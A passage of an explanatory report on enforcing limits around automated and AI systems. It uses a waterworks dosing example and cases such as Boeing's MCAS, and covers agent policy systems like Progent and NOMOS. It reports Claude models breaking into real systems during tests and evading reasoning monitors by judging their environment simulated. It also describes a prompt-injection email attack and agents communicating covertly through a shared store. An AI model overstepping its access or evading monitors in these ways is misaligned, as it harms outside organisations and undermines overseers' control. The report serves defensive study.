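A vehicle can also still be within its domain when a condition fails briefly. In another of SAE's examples, a car that needs visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where they have faded by following the vehicle ahead and using its map. If the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. The waterworks similarly needs to respond when a chlorine sensor drops out for ten minutes, but not when it drops out for ten seconds between proposals.

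According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer who has written down the domain must still show that the vehicle drives safely under the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

Detection is often the hardest of these. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred the driverless car company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. A rule to keep out of work zones would not have helped if the cars could not reliably recognize them. The department instead restricted the cars by place. A car can check on a map whether a road is a freeway, though the ban also rules out freeway trips with no construction.

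Regulators elsewhere are making such descriptions compulsory. A draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to describe the areas, roads, weather, lighting and traffic their systems can handle, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) announced that a related regulation on approving automated vehicles will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

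*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues for extending the operational design domain to AI in general. If developers don't state where they will use a general-purpose model, evaluators have too many possible uses to assess. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying a generic aircraft for every purpose. Khlaaf's version of the domain covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the groups at risk and the assets to protect. These categories are more useful for finding risks than for setting an automatic rule, because software can't measure whether a use of AI disadvantages a minority the way it can measure water temperature.

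A more basic objection is that engineers often use machine learning precisely because nobody can fully specify the conditions, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. The waterworks can't describe every kind of river water its software might have to handle, but it can limit the software to the temperatures and flows in which the software has already worked well.

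Even that leaves gaps, because separate ranges can include combinations of conditions in which the software has never run. It may have worked in very cold water and at very high flow, but never in both at once. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) concludes that such domains "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. The waterworks should therefore stop the software when any condition fails, but should not assume that it is safe whenever they all hold.

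### Actions whose meaning depends on context

A chlorine setting of 1.5 means the same thing every time, but the effect of a message depends on when it is sent. Suppose the waterworks wants its software to text residents when their water is unsafe to drink. The text protects them during a contamination, but the same words cause a panic when the water is safe, so limiting the wording can't prevent a false alarm. The waterworks can instead require two independent test results before a text goes out, or let the software draft the text and have a person send it.

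Removing a post raises the same difficulty. A post that contains a racist insult may be abuse or may describe abuse the author received. A boundary can limit how many posts the software removes in an hour. It can also require the software to notify the author and keep a copy so the platform can restore the post. These limits reduce the harm of a wrong removal, but they don't help the software tell the two kinds of post apart.

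Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that some properties can't be specified exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, Sapien has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about the particular text. That is better than no check, but the model can be wrong, so the boundary should still limit whatever can be counted, such as the number of recipients. A bad summary can do less damage if the assistant may email it only to the three people who attended a meeting than if it may email the whole company.

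### Many small actions

The hourly chlorine limit keeps small changes from adding up quickly, but the software can still cross the fixed range in two hours and 15 minutes. A daily limit would slow it further, though it might also prevent a needed change after a storm. The fixed range therefore has to be safe without cumulative limits, which mainly give people time to notice that something is wrong.

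Small actions can also add up across systems. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that are each allowed to write files to a shared store. If more than five of them write there within a day and read one another's files, they may have turned the store into a way of communicating that nobody planned or monitors. Its sample policy requires a security officer to approve any further writing in that case, even though each write would be acceptable on its own. Such a policy only works for patterns that someone has thought of. A simpler precaution is to set a combined limit for the whole group as well as a limit for each agent.

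### When a sensor is wrong

A limit on a system's actions may not limit their effects if the system acts on false information. MCAS, flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. The software relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position.

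In its review after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, FAA (2022) explained how these commands could accumulate. A faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with a switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. The limit on each command had also grown during development, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees according to a mailing list post by Daniels (2020), a software safety specialist.

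Boeing's corrections to MCAS match several parts of a boundary. The system now requires two sensors to agree, and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Its rate is limited because it can act only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also has a cumulative limit, which stops it from moving the stabilizer so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column. This limit is especially well chosen because it depends on whether people can recover, not just on how far the stabilizer has moved.

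The dosing software could fail in a similar way. The pump uses a flow meter to work out how much chlorine to add. At a setting of 1.5 mg/L and a flow of 400 cubic meters an hour, it adds 600 grams an hour. If the meter reads 400 when the true flow is 200, the water gets 3.0 mg/L, although the recorded setting is still 1.5. The software may respond to the high chlorine readings by lowering the setting, but the boundary stops it at 1.2 mg/L, where the water still gets 2.4 mg/L.

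The required conditions compare the measured chlorine with the setting because a wrong flow reading makes the pump add the wrong dose. Some chlorine always reacts with substances in the water, so the sensors should read less than the pump added. If the setting is 1.5 mg/L, 0.5 mg/L reacts and the meter shows twice the true flow, the pump adds 3 mg/L and the sensors read 2.5. That is above the setting, so the operator takes over. If the meter instead shows half the true flow, the pump adds only 0.75 mg/L and the sensors read 0.25, which is below the minimum of 0.5.

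The chlorine sensors can be wrong too. If the same deposit builds up on both, they may agree while reading 0.3 too low. The software would then raise the dose in small permitted steps, possibly to 1.8, and keep it there until someone tested a sample by hand. The waterworks should choose an upper limit at which the water is safe to drink for at least as long as the gap between those tests.

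## Enforcing the limits from outside the system

The waterworks now has written limits, but nothing enforces them yet. It could put them in the dosing software's instructions, train the software to respect them, or install an enforcement layer that checks each setting before the pump receives it. The enforcement layer is the only one of the three that still works when the software makes a mistake.

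### Why an instruction is a weak limit

A language model usually follows its instructions, but nothing forces it to. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an AI agent broke its instructions on τ²-bench, a test in which the agent serves customers under a company's written policy. In the airline tests, the agent's instructions included the policy, yet 66.3% of its tool calls that changed a booking or other record violated it. When a separate program checked each call against rules derived from the same policy, the figure was 2.6%.

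The agent ran on a fairly small model, and leading models may do better. Under a looser reading of when the agent must ask the customer to confirm, the first figure falls to 36.8%, which is still far too high for an airline to rely on the instructions alone.

Training can make violations rarer, but testers can't try every situation in which a system might fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models had been through their usual safety training. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but someone had wrongly connected the test environment to the internet.

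Anthropic then simulated part of the worst incident. The model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The scenario was designed to provoke the behavior, so these rates don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use. But they show that even after a large improvement between models, the rate can still be higher than anyone would accept as a limit.

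### Three requirements for a checking component

Security researchers in the 1970s used the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks a system's actions. Every action must pass through it, the system must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

**Every action must pass through the check.** If the waterworks puts its check in the screen where operators see proposals, software that still has the engineer's login can change the setpoint without using the screen. The check belongs where commands enter the pump's local controller, just as a broker's pre-trade checks belong where orders leave for the exchange. AI agents have more ways around a check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent can act and concluded that a gateway for tool requests covers only a few of them.

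Someone also has to check that the barrier exists. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the configuration was wrong. Anthropic now wants testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

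The waterworks can do the same before it connects the software. With the pump running into a test tank, an engineer uses the software's own computer and login to try five things:

1. Propose 1.81 mg/L. The layer should refuse.
2. Send a setting straight to the pump, bypassing the layer. The pump should ignore it.
3. Change another pump or a valve. The login should not allow it.
4. Edit the limits stored in the layer. This should fail too.
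5. Switch the layer off and propose a permitted setting. The pump should keep its present setting.

The engineer should test the network itself, because a network diagram shows only how someone meant to connect the equipment. They should repeat the tests after any change to the network, including changes made for other projects.

**The system cannot alter it.** This applies to the layer's information as well as its code. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the worst incident, because they concluded from it that the environment was simulated. Yu and colleagues' program relies only on tool outputs and the user's messages, not on the model's claims. The waterworks' layer should likewise read the pump setting and the sensors itself, and keep its own total of the past hour's changes.

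**People can verify it.** The dosing rule has only five checks. If the waterworks records settings in hundredths, there are 61 possible present settings, 41 hourly totals from 0 to 0.40, and 301 proposals from 0 to 3.00. The required conditions are either met or not, which doubles the number of combinations to about 1.5 million. A computer can test them all in seconds.

Such a test can find surprising mistakes. Many programming languages calculate 1.55 − 1.50 as very slightly more than 0.05, so a carelessly written rule limiting steps to 0.05 would refuse a permitted step. Storing the settings as whole numbers, 155 and 150, solves this.

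When a rule depends on a long history, a proof can cover cases that testing can't reach. *Tether* (2026) describes a 24-rule policy for AI agents with a computer-checked proof that certain violations, such as secret data reaching the agent, cannot occur in a sequence of any length. Nobody can prove anything similar about an AI classifier like the one in Claude Code, so a classifier is a poor replacement for fixed rules. It is still a useful addition to them because it can recognize dangers that no rule describes.

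### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a system step by step and can halt it. The paper proves that such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties.

The proof relies on the fact that the monitor has access only to the steps so far and must detect a violation after a finite number of them. Each forbidden sequence must therefore contain a point at which the violation is already certain. For the rule "the setting never exceeds 1.8", that point is the first step at which the setting goes above 1.8. The rule "someone eventually corrects a bad setting" has no such point, because the correction could always come later.

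In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but it can't make the seller provide the service, because the seller can just do nothing. Likewise, the layer at the waterworks can block an excessive dose, but it can't raise the dose if the river becomes dirtier and the software proposes nothing.

Halting the software also can't enforce a deadline. The rule "The operator never waits more than two minutes for an alert after a sensor fails" has the right form, but time keeps passing after the software stops, so the waterworks needs an alarm that goes off by itself. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's result in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The layer can't prevent a sensor from failing, but it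 can block every change the software proposes afterwards.

A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more limits than one that must allow or refuse it at once. *Kairos* (2026), a design for AI agents, holds actions because, it notes, monitors without this ability must sometimes refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. The dosing rule holds a proposal when it asks the supervisor to approve it. If the supervisor refuses, the layer must inform the software, which might otherwise calculate its next proposal as if the change had happened.

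Schneider's result also implies that a monitor can satisfy every rule of the form "this never happens" by blocking everything. A report that an enforcement layer stopped all harmful actions therefore means little unless it also gives the number of useful actions it stopped.

### The dosing rule in operation

Suppose the setting is 1.50 mg/L and the software proposes 1.58. The step of 0.08 exceeds the limit of 0.05. The layer could cut the proposal to 1.55, or refuse it and leave the setting at 1.50.

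Cutting the dose keeps it closer to what the software calculated than refusing it would, and the software can request the remaining 0.03 five minutes later. If the layer refuses the dose, it should send back the reason, because software that keeps proposing 1.58 will be refused each time.

But cutting can disguise a fault. If a misplaced decimal point makes the software propose 15.0 every time, a layer that cuts proposals will set 1.55, 1.60, 1.65 and 1.70 within 15 minutes, and the pump's record will show four ordinary changes. A layer that refuses will leave the dose at 1.50 and record four refusals, which an operator is much more likely to investigate. The waterworks' boundary requires refusal, and this is a good reason to keep that requirement. Cutting makes more sense for a system like a robot arm, where small speed corrections are routine and a slower movement still does the job.

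Now suppose the software proposes raising the setting by 0.05 every five minutes. The layer allows 1.55, 1.60, 1.65 and 1.70. The fifth proposal, 1.75, is within the range and the step is small enough, but it would bring the hour's total increase to 0.25. Unless the supervisor approves it, the layer keeps the pump at 1.70 until an hour after the first rise.

None of these checks detects the deposit that makes both chlorine sensors read 0.3 too low. Suppose 1.50 is the right dose and the software aims for a sensor reading of 1.0, because 0.5 mg/L reacts in the water. The sensors show 0.7, so the software raises the setting to 1.70 in four steps, waits for the hourly limit, and reaches 1.80 after 65 minutes. The sensors now read 1.0 and the software stops, although the water contains 1.3. The limits slow and cap the error but can't detect it, because the layer uses the same sensors as the software.

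### Credentials and physical limits

The dosing rule limits how the software uses the pump. Other designs limit what the software can reach or what the equipment can do.

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access it needs. Once the software has its read-only login, the waterworks can give the login for pump 1 to the layer alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same idea for AI agents, with a monitor that adds the credential to a request after approving it. The agent never holds the credential, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't steal it. The main drawback is that someone has to create, renew and withdraw all these accounts. Credentials also rarely limit amounts, so a login that can set the pump to 1.5 can usually set it to 15.

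A physical limit restricts the amount of chlorine, and no software error can change it. At a flow of 400 cubic meters an hour, the highest permitted setting uses 720 grams of chlorine an hour. If the waterworks installs a pump that can deliver at most 800 grams an hour, the dose at that flow can't exceed 2.0 mg/L. But the maximum dose varies with the flow. At 200 cubic meters an hour, the same pump could add 4.0 mg/L. At 600, it could add only 1.33 mg/L, which may be too little after heavy rain.

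An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless a set condition holds. For example, a flow switch can cut power to the chlorine pump when no water is moving, so that chlorine doesn't collect in a still pipe. Like a plant's independent safety system, it works regardless of the software's commands. But a stuck switch could cut off the chlorine while water is flowing, and staff may be tempted to disconnect an interlock that often trips for no reason. Changing an interlock takes engineering work, which is inconvenient but prevents anyone from widening the limit with a few clicks.

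### A simple controller in reserve

Blocking commands isn't enough for a process that needs constant control. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a replacement controller in three steps:

1. A complex controller runs the process while all goes well.
2. A monitor continually checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the process safe if it took over now.
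3. If the next command could take the process beyond that point, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

The switch to the simple controller has to happen well before the system is in danger. For example, a safety system shuts down the solvent tank at 95°C. The simple controller closes the steam valve whenever the tank is above 80°C, but heat left in the pipes can warm the solvent by another six degrees, so the controller must take over before the tank reaches 89°C.

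The complex controller can never use temperatures from 89 to 95°C, even when they would be safe, and the plant has to maintain two controllers. But engineers can update the complex controller without verifying it again, as they can with a separate safety system. The conventional rules that Google kept for its cooling system serve as a simple controller of this kind.

A shield intervenes less drastically. It leaves a learned controller in charge but filters its actions, either by removing unsafe options before the controller chooses or by correcting an unsafe choice afterwards. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, corrects the choice. It looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the AI's command, by minimizing

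(u − u_AI)².

For the dosing software's proposal of 1.58, the closest permitted setting is 1.55, so this method cuts instead of refusing.

*Safe-SDL* also restricts how quickly a process can approach a limit. If h is the remaining distance, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ sets how fast an approach the filter allows. For the solvent tank, h is 95 minus the temperature. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the tank may warm by 1.5°C a minute at 80°C, 0.5 at 90°C, and only 0.1 at 94°C. It can work close to the limit without crossing it, so the plant gives up less than it would with Simplex. But this works only if the engineers can predict how the steam affects the temperature and the valve can respond fast enough. A thermometer that reads too low defeats it, just as the faulty chlorine sensors defeated the dosing rule.

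### Rules for language-model agents

An AI agent usually acts through tool calls. Each call names a program, such as a payment tool, and gives it values, such as an account and an amount. Policy languages let people write rules about those names and values.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Another message contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

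In *Progent*, the language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, but a logic solver first compares them with the old ones. If the new rules allow no additional calls, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, a person must approve the change. Only 6% of changes in the tests needed approval. The solver thus detects one kind of expansion, but an inattentive person can still approve it.

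*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a household robot that is about to pour water has to stop if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Other responses include asking the user and carrying out a different action.

The table shows how these rules affected harmful actions and ordinary tasks. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office and personal tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads.

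| Test | Attacks or hazards that succeeded, without and with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Progent* on AgentDojo, by Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
| *Progent* on AgentDojo's banking tasks, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| *NOMOS* on the same banking tasks | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| *AgentSpec* with a simulated household robot | Up to 78.6% depending on the hazard, 0% | 58.6%, 54.3% |

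Yu and colleagues compared *Progent* with their own system using a smaller model and only 16 ordinary tasks, so the gap between 62.5% and 70.8% could be chance. Their explanation of the failures is more informative than the totals. *Progent* derives its rules from the user's request, and a request to "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name an account. The rules therefore couldn't require a particular account and could allow a payment to an attacker's.

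*NOMOS* takes its rules from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. That policy blocked the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. No rule about accounts can separate the two cases if the only evidence is a document that an attacker could have written, so someone has to confirm the account.

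Rules also take very little time to check compared with asking a person, which causes the long delays. *AgentSpec* needed one to three milliseconds per check, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task. *NOMOS* needed only microseconds. When Yu and colleagues instead had a language model check each call that changed something, the test runs took 74% longer.

### When the rules are wrong

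Turning a written policy into rules can introduce mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a language model do this and found that 37% of its proposed airline rules and 13% of its retail rules could not work properly. One required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers, so the agent could never start. Another would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

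Automatic checks caught these errors. Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded conversations to find rules that worked as written but blocked too much, checking which successful calls each rule would have refused. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool. This replay is shadow mode for the enforcement layer, and the waterworks could do the same by applying its rule to a year of settings that operators chose.

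General-purpose rules can flag an especially large share of harmless activity. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which generic rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If attacks are rare, most of the runs such rules flag will be harmless, as with the classifier that looked for harmful posts.

Good rules can sometimes help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks raised the success rate on τ²-bench by blocking mistakes that would have made the task impossible to complete. Yu and colleagues reported that success on the airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks on the same benchmark and found no significant effect, so an organization can't assume that another team's results will apply to its own agent and rules.

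### Stop controls and fallback states

No set of rules covers everything, so people also need a way to stop the whole system. The stop control should not depend on the system it stops. A button that sends the dosing software a command to close is useless if the software has frozen, but a switch in the enforcement layer can still block the software's commands. Operators also need to know they have the authority to use the stop control, which those at Yokkaichi apparently did not know.

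The fallback after a stop needs as much thought as the stop itself. If the waterworks stops the chlorine pump, untreated water flows into the storage tank, and staff have two hours to act before it leaves the tank. If it stops only the software, the pump continues at its last setting, between 1.2 and 1.8 mg/L, until an operator sets the dose by hand. Stopping only the software is the better fallback in most cases.

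It doesn't work if the flow meter is faulty, because every setting then gives the wrong dose. The operator has to bypass the meter, set the pump to a fixed output in grams an hour, and measure the flow another way.

Stopping a moving machine can be dangerous. In one of Wang and colleagues' driving scenarios, the car broke a traffic law by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle. A language model's rule for preventing collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five meters. The rule written by people adjusted the following distance and left room to yield or overtake. A car's fallback state should therefore be something like a controlled stop at the roadside, so some steering and braking must keep working after the main system fails.

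Stopping a task halfway can also cause problems. *Safe-SDL* treats each laboratory operation as a transaction. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks it against the limits before the robot moves. If something fails, the system aborts the operation and returns to the earlier state. It can release a reserved instrument this way, but it can't undo pouring a chemical. A laboratory therefore has to decide in advance which steps it can safely interrupt and which the robot should finish before stopping.

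A blocked action doesn't always justify stopping the agent. By default, *Progent* tells the agent why the action was blocked and lets it try something else, but it can also end the run or ask the user. An agent should also be able to abort its task. In the fourth incident Anthropic found, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to do so.

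## Deciding whether to allow the next step

With an enforcement layer in place, the waterworks can consider giving its dosing software more freedom. The manager wants the software to set the pump itself and inform the operator afterwards, instead of asking first. This would move the software from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale. Because the pump, the range and the hourly limit would stay the same, the change could look like just a new setting on a screen.

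The waterworks can decide in six steps: a written request, a hazard analysis, a trial in shadow mode, an independent review, a limited release that expires, and stopping criteria set before the release begins.

### The request and the hazard analysis

The request should name each new action in words that someone outside the project can check. For example, "The software may change the setting of pump 1, within the existing boundary, at any hour, without an operator's approval" is better than "Switch on automatic mode", which is too vague.

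It should also give the reason, because a smaller change may be enough. If operators are tired of clicking to approve every change, the software could make changes of up to 0.02 mg/L on its own and ask about larger ones. If the manager wants faster responses, removing approval would save only a few minutes, which matters little because treated water spends two hours in the tank.

In the hazard analysis, engineers take each new action and work out what happens if the software does it wrongly, too late or not at all:

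| What could go wrong | What limits the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The software raises the dose for no good reason | The range and the hourly limit | Up to 1.8 mg/L until someone tests a sample by hand |
| It lowers the dose when the river gets dirtier | The range and the minimum sensor reading | Weakly treated water in the tank |
| It does nothing when the dose should change | A separate alarm | The time the operator needs to respond |
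| The flow meter is wrong | The comparison of the sensors with the setting | A wrong dose until the operator bypasses the meter |
| Operators stop following the process | Practice at dosing by hand | A slower takeover when something fails |

The last row matters more once the software acts. Operators who approve every proposal have a reason to look at the dose every five minutes, and they lose that reason when the software no longer needs their approval. If an earlier analysis assumed that they would notice a fault within ten minutes, the engineers have to redo it, because that assumption may no longer hold.

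### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing did not consistently do this for MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines made the control column feel lighter in some extreme maneuvers than US rules allow, and Boeing added MCAS to correct this. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the first version could act only at high speeds and in conditions airline flights do not normally meet. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

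In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its maximum stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) explains that more movement was needed because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. But MCAS could now move the stabilizer four times as far, in conditions much closer to those of an ordinary flight.

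The safety assessment did not reflect MCAS's new limit, which Indonesian investigators found allowed far more movement than the assessment had originally specified (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS command as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the investigators found that this rating did not require a more rigorous analysis (AirInsight). Boeing therefore did not use a simulator to test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second.

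The assessment also depended on how fast pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, questioned Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee reports that Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA.

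Two senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing answered that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years, had disclosed its wider range, and had flown it with FAA staff on board during certification tests. According to AIN (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. A disclosure does little for a review unless it reaches the people who would have to redo their work.

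AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes an FAA spokesman as saying that the change to MCAS did not trigger another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, according to the inspector general's final report, quoted in The Columbian. Boeing did not list MCAS as one. It had a reason to play MCAS down, since an employee had written in 2013 that emphasizing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

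Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick. A written request listing the new actions MCAS would take on the 737 MAX would have made the differences hard to miss.

Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The waterworks can apply the same test to each row of its table by assuming the operator responds an hour late.

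### Why a good record of advice overstates readiness

Suppose the software has advised operators for a year, making about 105,000 proposals, and the water was never unsafe. That record reflects the software and the operators together. If operators rejected 40 dangerous proposals, then without them the software would have sent those 40 to the enforcement layer, which would have passed any within its limits.

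Even the count of rejections is lower than the number of dangerous proposals, because operators miss some. If a test with planted errors shows that operators catch 80%, 40 rejections imply about 50 dangerous proposals, about ten of which were approved. The water may have stayed safe because the errors were brief or the tank diluted their effects.

Acting also changes the data the software later receives. Suppose a fault makes it always propose 0.02 mg/L more than the current setting. If operators ignore the proposals and keep the dose at 1.50, the software proposes 1.52 all day, which looks harmless. Once the software controls the pump, each increase builds on the last. The setting reaches 1.70 after 45 minutes, stays there for a while because of the hourly limit, and reaches 1.80 after 80 minutes.

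If the software learns from past doses, it also loses a source of correction when it takes over from operators. While operators choose some of the doses, the data include alternatives to the software's choices, but afterward nearly all the data come from doses it chose itself.

Shadow mode deals with the first problem. During the trial, operators go back to choosing the dose by hand, and the software records its proposals without showing them. Engineers then examine every proposal that differs from the operator's choice by more than an agreed amount. They also check a random sample of the rest, because the operator and the software can make the same mistake.

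It doesn't solve the second problem, because the operators' doses still determine what the software measures next. To find a fault like the creeping 0.02, the waterworks has to let the software control something, such as a simulated plant or a pump that feeds a test tank.

### How much thirty days can prove

At 288 proposals a day, thirty days of shadow mode produce 30 × 288 = 8,640 proposals. Even if engineers find none of them unsafe, the true rate of unsafe proposals could be above zero. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high it could be.

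Let p be the chance that a proposal is unsafe, and suppose for now that the proposals are independent. The chance that all n proposals are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 8,640 proposals, the bound is 3/8,640, or one in 2,880. The software makes 288 proposals a day, so a month with no unsafe proposals is still compatible with an average rate of one every ten days.

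If the waterworks can accept only one unsafe proposal a year, p must be no more than about 1 in 105,000. Showing this takes three times as many proposals without a failure, about 315,000, or three years of shadow mode. If one unsafe proposal turns up, the trial has to last about four years and nine months in total. The supplier will probably update the software during that time, and the old record then counts only if the update clearly could not have affected the proposals.

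The proposals aren't independent, either. Two made five minutes apart use nearly the same water, weather and sensor readings, so if one is safe, the next probably is too. Suppose the software fails only in storms, and the thirty days included two. The waterworks then has two relevant trials instead of 8,640. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate in storms. Even software that fails in three storms out of four would have about a 6% chance of getting through both without a failure. To bring the bound down to 5%, the software would have to get through 59 storms without a failure.

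*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* recommends that agents gain autonomy in stages, from assistance to "governed autonomy", as they demonstrate reliability. It doesn't specify how much evidence each stage needs, and its example of an email agent illustrates the approach without testing it. For rare and serious failures, the evidence needed can be more than an organization will collect before release.

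### Relying on the limits instead

The waterworks can avoid the three-year wait if safety does not depend on the software being right. It can tolerate an unsafe proposal every ten days if the enforcement layer prevents these proposals from poisoning the water, by keeping every dose within a range that is safe for as long as staff need to notice a mistake.

The main evidence then comes from different tests. Chemists can treat river water samples at 1.2 and 1.8 mg/L and measure whether the germs die and the water is fit to drink. Engineers can test every combination of inputs to the dosing rule in seconds. Neither test requires knowing how the software chooses a dose, so the results still hold after its next update.

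Shadow mode is still useful for finding frequent faults and counting how often the software would reach a limit. If the software would request an exception from the supervisor 15 times a day, the waterworks needs to improve the software or reconsider the limit before allowing the next step.

Sometimes no fixed range is safe enough. If the river water needs at least 1.4 mg/L in summer, the present lower limit would let the software leave germs alive. The waterworks could raise the limit in summer or keep requiring the operator's approval for any reduction. If it can do neither, direct control is justified only if the software itself is reliable, and thirty days of data are far too few to show that.

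### Reviewers, expiry dates and stopping criteria

The person who approves the change should not gain from it. This rules out the project's leader, the supplier, and a manager whose budget improves if the works needs fewer operators. A water-quality specialist from another utility could make the decision, provided they can see all the rejected proposals and have the power to refuse the change.

Boeing employees did much of the review of the 737 MAX. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to the company, whose employees made findings on the agency's behalf. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that this arrangement did not give those employees enough independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of undue pressure on some of them, though it considered extensive delegation safe in principle if the regulator stays involved.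 When Boeing corrected MCAS after the crashes, the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings on the new design.

Independence can also make a reviewer too cautious. A reviewer who takes the blame for failures but gets no credit for successes has an incentive to refuse everything. The request should therefore include the problems that would continue if nothing changed, such as the dosing errors operators make at night.

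If the reviewer agrees, the waterworks starts with a limited release. For 60 days the software may change the dose without approval in steps of at most 0.02 mg/L, and operators decide on anything larger. On day 61 the enforcement layer automatically requires approval for every change again, so the release ends unless someone makes a case for continuing it. The expiry date should leave time to study the results before that decision, unlike in Florida, which decided to pay for more school drones before it had results.

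The waterworks also writes down in advance what will end the release early:

- The daily review of the log finds one unsafe setting.
- A sample tested by hand is outside the agreed range.
- The enforcement layer refuses more than three proposals in a day.
- An operator takes more than ten minutes to switch to manual dosing in an unannounced drill.

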